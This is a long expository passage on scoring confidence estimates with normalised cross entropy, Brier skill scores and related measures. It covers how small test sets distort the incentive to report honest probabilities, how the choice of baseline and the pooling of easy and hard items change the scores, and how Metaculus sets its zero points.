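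Other authors attach different weights to the same scores. Ferrer and Ramos get cross entropy from uniform weights because they first divide the costs of the two kinds of mistake by factors that become small near the ends of the range. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the Brier score equals the uniform average of the costs, but with the costs they define, the average is half the Brier score. Neither difference affects a skill score.

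### Arguments for each rule

One well-known argument for the log score is that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. *Heckerthoughts* (2023) calls such a rule local and explains that, under some technical conditions, the log score is essentially the only local proper rule when there are three or more possible outcomes. This is a good reason to use it for forecasts with many categories, where a Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. But locality doesn't help in choosing a rule for correctness labels, which have only two possible values. The probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every rule is local.

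A better argument for the log score is its units. A difference of 0.3 bits means the same thing for any set of predictions, either a shorter message or a faster-growing stake. For this reason, Roulston and Smith think the log score has a more robust philosophical basis than the Brier score. Squared error also has a practical meaning in terms of decision costs, but only for someone who considers all costs of checking equally relevant.

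The main disagreement is over extreme confidences. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, since it gives forecasters a reason to think hard before they call something nearly impossible. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the penalty for such forecasts is too severe. For someone who insures against rare disasters, a forecast of one in a million for something that happens one time in a thousand is a serious error, and a score that barely penalises it is not much use. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 doesn't matter to an editor who checks only words with confidence below 0.8.

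The weights used by log loss are also hard to justify as a description of real users. They grow so fast towards 0 and 1 that their total is infinite. Roulston and Smith note that there is no decision to make at those two points, since someone whose check costs nothing will always check. So no actual population of users has costs distributed exactly this way unless we cut off the extremes.

The Brier score also needs no replacement values for confidences of 0 and 1, so every program gets the same result from the same data. It is less sensitive to wrong labels, too. If a mistake in the reference transcript gives the label 0 to a correct word with a confidence of 0.9999999, the word adds 23 bits to the log loss but only 1 to the squared error. Where labels come from automatic alignment or hurried annotators, a few such cases could largely determine the NCE.

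Both rules include costs that no user would ever have. The medical statisticians Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers raised this objection to the Brier score in 2017, because doctors consider only a narrow range of thresholds for a given treatment. Flores and colleagues answer it with versions of both scores that cover only a chosen range of costs. To calculate them, we move every probability outside the range to its nearest end, compute the loss, and subtract the loss that perfect predictions would have after the same change. If checking a word always costs at least 5% of the damage, every confidence above 0.95 becomes 0.95, so 0.99 and 0.999 get the same score. These scores are proper but not strictly proper, because they can't distinguish between probabilities beyond the same end of the range.

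Restricting the range of thresholds can reverse the ranking of two models. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, for which guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. Over the full range of thresholds, a model trained for a 2% threshold had a worse log loss than the same kind of model trained without one (0.193 against 0.155), but it did better within the recommended range (0.0123 against 0.0153).

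When it isn't known who will use the confidence estimates, it makes sense to report both NCE and the Brier skill score, which takes one more line of code. If the NCE is far below the Brier skill score, as it was for AT&T's recogniser, the cause is probably a few extreme confidences or many fairly extreme ones. Machine-learning papers often report neither score. Flores and colleagues had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and fewer than 15% of those that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported any proper scoring rule.

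### Other names, and a reversed sign

Several fields have arrived at the same formula or a close variant. In the table, CE is cross entropy, IGN is mean ignorance, L is the probability a model assigns to the whole series of outcomes, and I(Y; C) is the mutual information between correctness and confidence. The last column applies each formula to the original ten predictions.

| Name | Field | Formula | Better | Ten predictions |
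|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised cross entropy | Speech recognition | 1 − CE/H(p) | Higher | 0.415 |
| Ignorance skill score | Weather forecasting | 1 − IGN/IGN of the reference | Higher | 0.415 |
| McFadden's pseudo R² | Econometrics | 1 − ln L(model)/ln L(constant) | Higher | 0.415 |
| Relative information gain | Advertising-click prediction | 1 − CE/H(p) | Higher | 0.415 |
| Uncertainty coefficient | Statistics | I(Y; C)/H(Y) | Higher | 0.618 |
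| Brier skill score | Weather forecasting | 1 − BS/(p(1 − p)) | Higher | 0.481 |
| Normalised entropy | Advertising-click prediction | CE/H(p) | Lower | 0.585 |
| Normalised cross entropy in Ferrer and Ramos | Machine learning | CE/H(p) | Lower | 0.585 |

In the formulas for click prediction, the label is instead 1 if a person clicked on the advertisement and 0 if not, and p is the average click rate. McFadden's pseudo R² usually describes how well a regression model fits the data it was fitted to. If the model has a constant term and is fitted by maximum likelihood, it can't fit those data worse than the constant alone, so the value isn't negative, whereas NCE can be negative on new data.

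The uncertainty coefficient is the normalised mutual information discussed earlier, so for the ten predictions it equals the over-optimistic score after perfect recalibration.

Weather forecasters sometimes subtract scores instead of dividing them. Roulston and Smith measure skill as the difference in ignorance, in bits, between two forecasts. For continuous quantities such as temperature, they suggest splitting the range into n categories that are equally likely according to climatology, then dividing the ignorance by log₂(n) to get the "fractional ignorance". A value above 1 means that the forecast contains less information than climatology.

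The difference most likely to cause mistakes is that Ferrer and Ramos use the name NCE for the ratio CE/H(p), without subtracting it from 1. In their convention lower is better, a perfect system scores 0, and a value above 1 means the system is worse than one that always reports the base rates. They also usually apply it to the probabilities of all the classes a system can choose from, in which case H(p) is the entropy of the class frequencies, not of correctness.

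A negative NCE must come from the speech convention, and an NCE above 1 must be the ratio. A value between 0 and 1 could follow either convention. An NCE of 0.2, for example, means that the confidences removed 20% of the uncertainty under the speech convention, but 80% if it is the ratio. If a paper doesn't give the formula but supplies its code, readers can identify the convention by scoring a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy, which gives 0 under the speech convention and 1 under the ratio.

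## Does the normalised score still reward honest probabilities?

Under log loss, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they believe. This is still true after dividing by the baseline entropy when we compare confidence estimates for one set of predictions, because they all share the same baseline. It isn't quite true for a forecaster who must report before anyone knows how many of the predictions are correct. The distortion is large with three predictions but too small to matter with a hundred.

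### Comparing estimators on the same predictions

If two methods, A and B, supply confidences for the same words, they share the baseline entropy H(p), and the difference between their scores is

NCE(A) − NCE(B) = (CE(B) − CE(A)) / H(p)

H(p) is positive, so the method with the lower cross entropy always has the higher NCE.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) makes the same claim about skill scores in general, that they rank forecasts in the same order as the underlying scores and so give forecasters the right incentive. But its definition uses expected scores, which are averages over an unlimited number of forecasts. This makes the denominator a fixed number, whereas in a real test it depends on how many predictions happen to be correct.

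### Three predictions

Suppose a forecaster must give the same confidence to three independent predictions, each with a true chance of 0.8 of being correct. The score is undefined if all three are correct or all three wrong, and the organisers discard those cases.

| Correct predictions | Probability | Baseline entropy (bits) | NCE if the report is 0.8 | NCE if the report is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
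| 3 | 0.512 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.918 | −0.077 | −0.015 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.918 | −0.803 | −0.227 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Only the two middle rows count. Two correct predictions are four times as likely as one, so the expected fraction correct across these rows is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The baseline entropy is the same in both rows, so reporting 0.6 gives the best average score. That score is −0.057, while reporting the honest 0.8 gives −0.222.

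The forecaster gains by understating the confidence because the organisers throw away the sets in which every prediction was correct, which are more than half of all sets. The score is undefined for those sets, and setting it to 0 wouldn't help because it still wouldn't depend on the confidence the forecaster reports.

### Larger test sets

With more predictions the discarded cases become rare, but a second effect appears. Let p̂ be the fraction of the n predictions that turn out correct. A common confidence q has the expected score

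E[NCE] = 1 + E[(p̂ log₂(q) + (1 − p̂) log₂(1 − q)) / H(p̂)]

Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives the best report:

q* = E[p̂ / H(p̂)] / E[1 / H(p̂)]

This is an average of p̂ over possible test sets, each weighted by 1/H(p̂). When average accuracy is above one half, a test set with an unusually high number of correct predictions has a low baseline entropy and therefore a high weight. The best report therefore shifts towards the accuracy of those sets.

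To find the size of the shift, we can approximate 1/H(p̂) by a straight line near the true chance p:

1/H(p̂) ≈ (1/H) × (1 − (H′/H)(p̂ − p))

Here H is the baseline entropy at p, and H′ is its slope there, log₂((1 − p)/p). The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n, so putting the line into the formula for q* gives

q* − p ≈ −(H′/H) × p(1 − p)/n

At p = 0.8 the entropy is 0.722 bits and its slope is −2. With 100 predictions the shift is approximately 2.77 × 0.16/100, or +0.0044, compared with an exact value of +0.0047. The next table gives exact values of the best report and the average gain from using it instead of 0.8.

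| Predictions in the test set | Best report when the true chance is 0.8 | Expected gain in NCE over reporting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.164 |
| 5 | 0.718 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.804 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.824 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.805 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.800 | less than 0.0001 |

The value at ten predictions is near-perfect only because two effects happen to cancel at that size. Discarding the all-correct sets lowers the reported probability, and the unequal weights raise it.

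The relevant n is the number of predictions used to calculate each ratio. Calculating NCE separately for 10,000 short sentences and averaging the results therefore has all the problems of a small test set, even though the full test set is large.

### What forecasters found out in 1973

Murphy studied the problem for the Brier score in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), where hedging means reporting something other than what one believes. He examined one skill score defined on individual forecasts and one defined on collections of forecasts, and found both improper. The individual version may encourage considerable hedging. The collective version encourages only modest hedging, which decreases as the collection grows, and Murphy describes this version as approximately strictly proper for collections of about 100 forecasts or more.

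The same is true of log loss, and an example shows why normalising one prediction at a time is so harmful. Suppose we divide the loss on each prediction by the loss the constant 0.8 would have had on it, then average the ratios. The divisor is 0.322 bits if the prediction is correct and 2.322 bits if it is wrong, so each bit lost on a wrong prediction counts only about a seventh as much as a bit lost on a correct one. A forecaster who believes 0.8 then gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.97.

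Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are "generally improper", even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, and reject a 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is proper. They also cite Murphy's result that the benefits of hedging become negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, and say that similar arguments may apply to skill scores based on other rules. The calculation above confirms this for NCE with a common confidence.

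*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) explains the cause most clearly. Most scores are an average of losses, where the loss on each forecast doesn't depend on the outcomes of the others. A skill score with a baseline from the test data isn't such an average, because every outcome also changes the denominator. If the base rate comes from other data and the denominator is constant, the skill score is proper at any sample size.

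Both conditions are needed. Suppose we take an accuracy of 80% from earlier data but divide by the test-set loss of the constant 0.8. That loss still varies with the number of correct predictions, and near 80% it varies at the same rate as H(p̂), so the distortion with 100 predictions is again about 0.0044. Dividing by the fixed number 0.722 removes the distortion.

Murphy also identified standardised versions of the Brier score that are strictly proper. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, includes a proof that its Brier skill score is strictly proper for each question. So a normalised score can reward honest probabilities without any distortion. But with a few hundred predictions or more, making NCE strictly proper is hardly worth losing comparability with published results.

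### A baseline with hindsight

Small test sets also lower the scores, though this doesn't tempt anyone to misreport. A forecaster who always reports the past average usually scores slightly below 0, because the baseline is the test set's own average accuracy.

Suppose this forecaster knows the true long-run accuracy p and reports that. On a test set with average accuracy p̂, the score is −D/H(p̂), where D is the relative entropy between p̂ and p. For small gaps D is about (p̂ − p)²/(2p(1 − p) ln 2). The average squared gap is p(1 − p)/n, so D averages about

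1/(2n ln 2) = 0.72/n bits

With 100 predictions that is 0.0072 bits, and dividing by 0.722, the baseline entropy at 80% accuracy, gives a score of about −0.01. With 1,000 predictions the score is −0.001. The penalty is larger when errors are rare. At 95% accuracy, an exact calculation for 100 predictions gives about −0.04, because some test sets contain only one or two errors and so have a tiny baseline entropy.

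This qualifies Ferrer and Ramos's statement that a well-calibrated system never does worse than the naive one. The statement holds if the system is calibrated with respect to the test data itself. A system calibrated in the long run can score slightly below zero on a sample, so a score of −0.01 from 100 predictions is not evidence of bad confidences. On average, the measured saving over the constant is about 0.72/n bits too small for every system tested on the same data. Anyone working with a small test set can add that amount back to the baseline.

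Even some skilful forecasts score below zero against the long-run average, so some forecasters want "equitable" scores, which give every constant forecast the same expected score.

A strictly proper score can't be equitable. If 80% of predictions are correct, strict propriety requires a constant 0.8 to beat a constant 0.6 on average, whereas equitability requires them to tie. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that even an ordinary proper score can't be equitable if it is an average of smooth losses. But *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) shows that a score can be both proper and equitable if we drop the smoothness requirement.

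Suppose that, in the earlier editor example, a check costs 0.2 of the damage from an uncaught error, and 80% of the words are correct. An editor who checks every word wastes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per word, and one who checks none wastes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Every constant confidence leads to one policy or the other, so all constants tie. An honest report is never worse than any other, but the score can't distinguish 0.81 from 0.99, since neither leads to a check. That is a serious drawback to accept just so that useless forecasts score equally. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more fundamental than equal treatment, and suggest that a system should have to beat the best of all unskilled forecasts. NCE already sets this standard, because p̂ is the best possible constant for the test set.

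### Wheatcroft's case against skill scores

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that forecasters should stop converting proper scores into skill scores. Besides the bias in small samples, he objects that a perfect score is usually unattainable and that the conversion loses the original score's clear unit.

A perfect score requires certainty about every outcome. Weather forecasters can't achieve one because nobody can measure the current state of the atmosphere exactly, so a skill score of 0.3 may wrongly suggest that there is a lot left to improve. The same can happen with confidence estimates. Suppose half of the predictions have a true chance of 0.9 of being correct, the other half have 0.7, and the system has no information that could tell us more. Honest confidences would lose 0.675 bits on average against a baseline of 0.722,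 so the highest attainable NCE is 0.065.

Wheatcroft would prefer to measure progress towards the best attainable forecast, but he concedes that nobody knows its score. Pohle and colleagues also accept that forecasts usually can't reach the upper bound, but still recommend skill scores. The limit is also less rigid for confidence estimates than for weather forecasts. A word is already either correct or incorrect when the recogniser outputs it, and a person listening to the recording could often tell which. The ceiling of 0.065 depends on the information the system uses, so a second system with better information could exceed it. Given the objection, we can't read 1 − NCE as room for improvement, but we can still read NCE as the share of uncertainty removed.

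The bias comes from dividing by a noisy number. Suppose two equally good forecasters differ only by luck, with losses of 3 and 4 in one test and 4 and 3 in the next. The differences in loss average zero, but the first forecaster's skill scores against the second are 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 and 1 − 4/3 = −0.33, which average −0.04.

Wheatcroft derives the exact bias for one case, in which two equally accurate systems forecast a quantity with normally distributed errors. The skill score for mean squared error should be 0, but its expected value is 1 − N/(N − 2) for N forecasts, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred.

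He then simulated probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. For each event he drew two random numbers between 0 and 1 and gave one to each forecaster. A coin toss decided which was the true probability, and he drew the outcome from it, so neither forecaster is better in the long run. Over many repetitions, the differences in log loss and Brier score showed no apparent bias, but both skill scores were biased. A test based on the skill score would therefore conclude too often that the reference forecaster was superior.

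The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so it is serious for twenty seasonal weather forecasts but trivial for 10,000 transcribed words. It can't change which of two systems scores higher on the same predictions, since both scores have the same denominator. Switching to differences in bits doesn't remove all of the bias. H(p̂) − CE is still about 0.72/n bits too low because NCE's baseline is calculated from the outcomes, whereas Wheatcroft's reference forecasts were fixed in advance.

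His objection about units is the hardest to dismiss. A saving of 0.3 bits means that the confidences gave the actual outcomes 2 to the power 0.3, or 1.23, times as much probability as the constant did (as a geometric mean). An NCE of 0.415 isn't enough to calculate this factor, which also depends on accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that NCE corresponds to a saving of 0.300 bits and a factor of 1.23, but at 95% accuracy it corresponds to only 0.119 bits and a factor of 1.09. Wheatcroft adds that practical value isn't proportional to the share of possible bits saved.

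Ferrer and Ramos, by contrast, normalise cross entropy so that readers can tell immediately whether a system beats one that ignores its input. Pohle and colleagues likewise argue that a 10% improvement over a benchmark might justify adopting a new method, while 1% might not, and that readers can't judge this from the raw difference.

Both views have merit, and a paper can address both by reporting the average accuracy beside the NCE. Readers can then calculate H(p) and multiply it by the NCE to recover the saving in bits.

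Pohle and colleagues exclude the log score from their skill scores, and Wheatcroft considers the skill form uninformative for continuous forecasts. Those problems arise with quantities such as temperature, where a forecast is a probability density. A density can exceed 1, so log loss can be negative and has no lower limit. A correctness label has only two values, so log loss can't fall below 0 and the problem doesn't occur.

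### How sure is the score?

Like any average over a sample, an NCE needs a margin of error. The ten predictions in the running example saved an average of 0.30 bits compared with the constant 0.8, but individual savings ranged from −0.42 to 1.81 bits. The standard error of the average is 0.21 bits, so a rough 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.7 bits. The score of 0.415 is therefore compatible with confidences that are no better than the constant 0.8. With the same spread, narrowing the interval to ±0.02 bits would take more than 4,000 independent predictions.

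To compare two estimators on the same predictions, it is best to subtract their log losses prediction by prediction and then average the differences. Much of the variation comes from surprising outcomes that raise both losses, and the subtraction removes it. Gillick and colleagues did this in 1997 to compare two formulas for turning their five clues into a confidence. On Switchboard and on the Wall Street Journal speech, the formulas differed by only a few thousandths of a bit per word, yet a paired test gave p-values below 0.001. On the two CallHome sets, the p-values were about 0.5. A difference that small may be real but not worth pursuing, which is a reason to publish the difference in bits as well as the p-value.

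Their test assumed that the words were independent. Errors usually cluster, because a strong accent, a noisy line or an unfamiliar subject can cause errors in many words in a row. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that ignoring the correlation between samples from the same speaker makes the intervals too narrow. In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019), keeping related utterances together in the analysis made the intervals for differences in word error rate about 1.5 times as wide on conversational speech and twice as wide on recorded meetings, where the increase was equivalent to losing three quarters of the data.

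The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole speakers:

1. Draw speakers at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the cross entropy, the average accuracy and the NCE from all the words of the drawn speakers. To compare two systems, use the same draw for both and record the difference in bits.
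3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The average accuracy has to be recalculated in every draw, because the baseline is uncertain too. *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (2020) used this procedure for a normalised cross entropy, though with a fixed baseline of 0.5. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) applies it to differences in bits, and keeps each speaker's data in only one of the sets used for fitting, selection and reporting. For questions put to a language model, the natural unit may be the source document or the topic. Whatever the unit, there should be a fair number of them, since 10,000 words from four speakers count as only four units.

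Clustering also makes the small-sample effects described above larger. If 100 words carry as much information as 25 independent ones, a forecaster who reports the true long-run accuracy of 80% scores about −0.05 on average instead of −0.01.

Papers that compare many systems need wider intervals. With ten independent comparisons at the 95% level, the chance that at least one interval misses its true value can be as high as 40%. Pohle and colleagues recommend bands that cover all the true values at once. Their simplest version, the Bonferroni band, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, this widens each interval from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors on either side.

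## Which baseline should count as chance?

A score of 0 means the confidences did as well as some reference, and the average accuracy of the test set is only one possible reference. The ten predictions from the running example can show how much the score depends on this choice.

Suppose the six words with a confidence of 0.9 came from a clear recording and the other four from a noisy one. A user who has only seen results for clear recordings, where 90% of words were correct, might expect 90% everywhere. A user who has seen results for both kinds might expect 90% on clear recordings and 50% on noisy ones. A user who has seen no results might give every word a 50% chance of being correct.

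| Baseline | Loss of the baseline (bits) | Score of the confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set accuracy, 80% | 7.22 | 0.415 |
| Accuracy carried over from earlier data, 90% | 7.86 | 0.463 |
| Coin flip, 50% | 10.00 | 0.578 |
| Earlier rate for each group, 90% or 50% | 4.91 | 0.140 |

The confidences' loss is 4.22 bits in every row, so only the denominator changes. Switching baselines therefore changes the scores of two estimators on the same predictions, but it can't change which one scores higher.

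Only the first baseline uses information that nobody had when the system gave its confidences. It has the lowest loss of any constant, so every other constant gives a score at least as high. This hindsight has little effect unless the test set is small. The first baseline is useful for public evaluations because anyone can calculate it from the labels, without agreeing on which earlier data to use.

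The carried-over rate is closer to what a user would have done without confidences, and Gillick and colleagues chose it as their baseline in 1997. But it can be badly out of date, and then almost any confidence estimates will score better than it does. The user in the earlier example carries over 95% from audiobooks to Common Voice, where perhaps 55% of the words are correct. Against that outdated constant, Jia and Van hamme's raw word confidences would score about 0.26 instead of −0.485.

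A coin flip is the easiest baseline to beat, because it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.5 even though the system is usually right. At 80% accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.8 scores 0.278 against a coin flip, almost half of the 0.578 in the table. A constant 0.95 at 95% accuracy scores 0.714, and a constant 0.99 at 99% accuracy scores 0.919, although neither helps identify which predictions are wrong. CAWCR likewise advises weather forecasters that random chance is usually not the best reference and that climatology may be better.

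The group rates are the hardest of the four baselines to beat. The six clear words have a confidence of 0.9, exactly what the user expected, so they save no bits. The whole saving of 0.69 bits comes from the four noisy words.

### Mixing easy and hard items

The large drop from 0.415 to 0.140 has a general cause. Suppose half the items in a test set are easy and 90% of them are correct, while the other half are hard and 50% of them are correct. An estimator gives 0.9 to every easy item and 0.5 to every hard one. Within each group, its confidence is constant and equal to the group's average accuracy, so its NCE is 0.

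Average accuracy on the pooled test set is 70%, which gives a baseline entropy of 0.881 bits. The estimator's loss averages 0.469 bits on easy items and 1 bit on hard ones, or 0.734 bits overall. Its score is therefore 1 − 0.734/0.881 = 0.167, although its estimates don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group. The score rises as the groups' accuracies move further apart, even if overall accuracy stays at 70%.

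| Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items | Pooled NCE of an estimator that uses only the group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.040 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.167 |
| 99% | 41% | 0.400 |

We can separate the two sources of skill. Let B be the score of the group rates against the pooled average, and let W be the score of the confidences against the group rates. The uncertainty that remains after both steps is the product of what each step leaves:

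1 − NCE = (1 − B) × (1 − W)

For the ten predictions B is 0.320 and W is 0.140, and 0.680 × 0.860 = 0.585, which gives the familiar 0.415.

A large B also shrinks the differences between estimators' pooled scores. If the group alone removes 90% of the uncertainty, an estimator with a W of 0.1 has a pooled score of 0.91, and a far better one with a W of 0.5 has 0.95.

### Two islands

Weather forecasters have the same problem when they pool places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where no forecast can do better than each island's long-run probabilities. The temperature averages +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, and the forecasts give the probability that it will be above zero.

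Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days per island, drawing forecasts and weather independently from the same distribution, so the forecasts were useless on either island. But the usual calculation pools the islands and uses a reference probability of 50%, so three common skill scores rose as α increased. With α = 1, the true probabilities are 84% and 16%. By our calculation, forecasters who report them have a Brier skill score of 0.47 against the pooled reference, and 0.37 on the log-loss version.

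Pooling also gives more weight to groups with more uncertainty. In the example with easy and hard items, the baseline entropies are 0.469 bits and 1 bit. An estimator that scores 0.5 on the easy items and 0 on the hard ones lowers cross entropy by 0.235 bits per easy item, and its overall score against the group rates is 0.16. If it instead scores 0.5 on the hard items and 0 on the easy ones, its overall score is 0.34. Averaging the two group scores gives 0.25 in both cases.

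Hamill and Juras present both methods and think the simple average of group scores may better match a forecaster's intuition. For confidence estimates, the single ratio seems the better choice because it gives each saved bit the same weight in every group and always ranks estimators by their total loss. The simple average is also undefined if any group has no errors.

The effect can be large on real forecasts. Hamill and Juras examined 25 years of January and February forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day across the contiguous United States. They used the equitable threat score, which grades yes-or-no forecasts after removing the hits expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled every location (the match with our NCE is a coincidence) and about 0.28 when they averaged over six climate classes. Part of this gap reflects real skill, because the forecasts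 were better in places where heavy rain is common, and those places dominated the pooled figure.

One recommendation is to check that the no-skill forecast scores zero before trusting a skill score, which takes only a minute. For confidence estimates, this means submitting each group's accuracy rate as if it were a confidence. If these rates score 0.3, an estimator that scores 0.35 is only 0.05 better than the no-skill forecast.

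Group rates have to be estimated from data, however. In the example, all six clear words were correct and half of the noisy ones were. If we took these rates from the test set instead of earlier records, the baseline's total loss would be only 4 bits, all from the noisy words, and the confidences would score −0.056. Smaller groups make this worse, until each word is its own group and the baseline is perfect. Estimating each word's rate from the other words in its group avoids this but introduces a bias. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that removing a correct answer lowers the rate among the remaining ones and removing an incorrect answer raises it. So within a group, this baseline always gives wrong answers a higher rate than right ones.

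### Predicting whether an agent will fail

We can separate B and W on real data using the log losses in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, and compares predictors of the outcomes of 6,727 runs by 17 models. About 58% of the runs failed. One predictor used only the results of the same model's other attempts at the same task. Another used only the current run, including message lengths, repetition and signs of errors. A third used both. We recomputed the last column from the paper's losses.

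| Information used | Log loss (natural logarithms) | NCE against the pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| Other attempts at the task | 0.350 | 0.49 |
| Current run | 0.606 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.340 | 0.50 |

The third predictor's score falls from 0.50 to about 0.03 when the first predictor is the baseline. The history consisted of about two other attempts, since the data had about three per model and task. A longer history would probably have been even harder to beat.

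The problem is harder to see with ROC area, which has no baseline that we could replace. On a larger set of programming runs, scoring every run by its task's failure rate gave a pooled ROC area of 0.945, but exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task. Bulut got a pooled area of 0.873 on 192,315 answers to mathematics problems using only the success of other attempts at each problem. He then rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal state after four tokens. Its ROC area was 0.849 on the pooled answers and 0.496 within problems.

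*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can even reverse a ranking by ROC area, so that the method that is better in every part of a benchmark comes second overall. This can't happen with NCE, because an estimator with the lower log loss in every group also has the lower total loss, and therefore the higher pooled score.

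### When knowing the difficulty deserves credit

The 0.167 in the pooled example can reflect real information, depending on what the reader already knows. Residents of the two islands learn nothing from the forecasts, but a traveller who doesn't know which island the ship has reached learns a lot. Likewise, a confidence estimate that identifies a question as hard is useful to anyone who didn't already know it was hard.

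An editor with ten recordings and time to correct three can use confidences to pick out the noisy recordings, even if every word in those recordings has a similarly low confidence. Gillick and colleagues found that their confidences worked well for this purpose. Across the speakers in each of their four collections, average confidence and average accuracy had correlations between 0.82 and 0.89. They calculated the correlations separately for each collection because plotting all four together could exaggerate the relationship. Once the editor has opened a noisy recording, though, similarly low confidences on every word don't help find the errors in it.

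Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this difference by replaying recorded runs on 500 programming tasks. With a budget of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Ranking them by another model's success rate divided by each task's usual token use solved about 167, though some of this gain may have come from knowing the token use. Stopping runs that looked likely to fail was much less useful. In a similar test with a second model, stopping runs would have helped only if the predictor had a ROC area of about 0.84 to 0.93 among runs of the same task, but early predictors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

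The two kinds of information can also appear at different points in an answer. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how certain five language models were of each token in their answers to mathematics and science questions. Certainty early in an answer mostly reflected how hard the question was. A weaker signal of whether that particular answer was correct was concentrated near the end. The researchers used the early signal to decide how many answers to generate and the late one to weight the votes among them. This method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a plain vote among 256 answers, and used 82.4% fewer tokens.

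The right baseline is whatever the user would have relied on without the confidences. If users can already tell which items are hard, because they know the recording, the task or the speaker, the group rates are the fair comparison. If the system has to identify the hard items, the pooled average is fair, and the system deserves the credit it gets for doing so. When the readers' situation is unknown, a paper can report the pooled NCE together with B, the score of the group rates alone.

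### Word error rate gives the wrong constant

In speech recognition, some papers describe the baseline as one minus the word error rate, the confusion that Gillick and colleagues warned against. Using that baseline can give a positive score to confidences that contain no information. Suppose a speaker says 100 words, and the recogniser gets 80 right, replaces 8, omits 12 and adds 2. The average accuracy is 80/90, or 88.9%, but one minus the word error rate is 78%, mainly because it counts the omitted words as errors. With 78% as the baseline, a system that gave every word a confidence of 0.889 would score 0.10 instead of 0.

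The mistaken baseline, one minus the word error rate, can be negative if the recogniser adds enough words, so it isn't always a valid probability. Suppose a speaker says 10 words and the recogniser outputs 25, of which 8 are right, 2 are replacements and 15 are additions. The word error rate is 170%, which makes the mistaken baseline −70%, while the average accuracy is 32%.

Laptev and Ginsburg give the zero point as one minus the word error rate, but they removed all omitted words before scoring, so their labels give a different constant. With an error rate of 5.1%, the two constants can't differ by more than about five percentage points. Their description doesn't show which one their program used. NIST's formula divides by the number of output words, and a program that follows it is correct even if the accompanying paper describes the baseline differently.

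### How Metaculus sets its zero

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events, and it uses two different zero points. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the Baseline score compares a forecast with a fixed chance level of 50% for yes-or-no questions, or 1/N for questions with N options. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × (log₂(P) + 1)

where P is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer would score 100. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897. This is the coin-flip baseline on a different scale, and the ten predictions would average +57.8.

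The Peer score compares a forecast with the other forecasts on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score, ln(P), and everyone else's. The next table gives both scores for three people who forecast an event that then happened.

| Forecast | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +84.8 | +26.2 |
| 80% | +67.8 | +8.5 |
| 60% | +26.3 | −34.7 |

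All three beat the coin flip, but the third did worse than the other two. Everyone can get a high Baseline score on an easy question, but Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a forecaster can get a high one only by doing better than others on the same question. Metaculus describes the flat 50% as "pretty easy to beat". As of November 2023, the median Baseline score on yes-or-no questions was +17 and the median Peer score was +2.

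The Peer score, however, has no fixed standard. A mediocre forecaster can score well among poor ones, and nobody's score changes if everybody improves equally. The zero point also affects whether people take part, since Metaculus gives 0 for the time before a person's first forecast. Anyone who expects to beat a coin flip therefore gains by forecasting early under the Baseline score, but someone who expects to do worse than the others is better off not forecasting under the Peer score.

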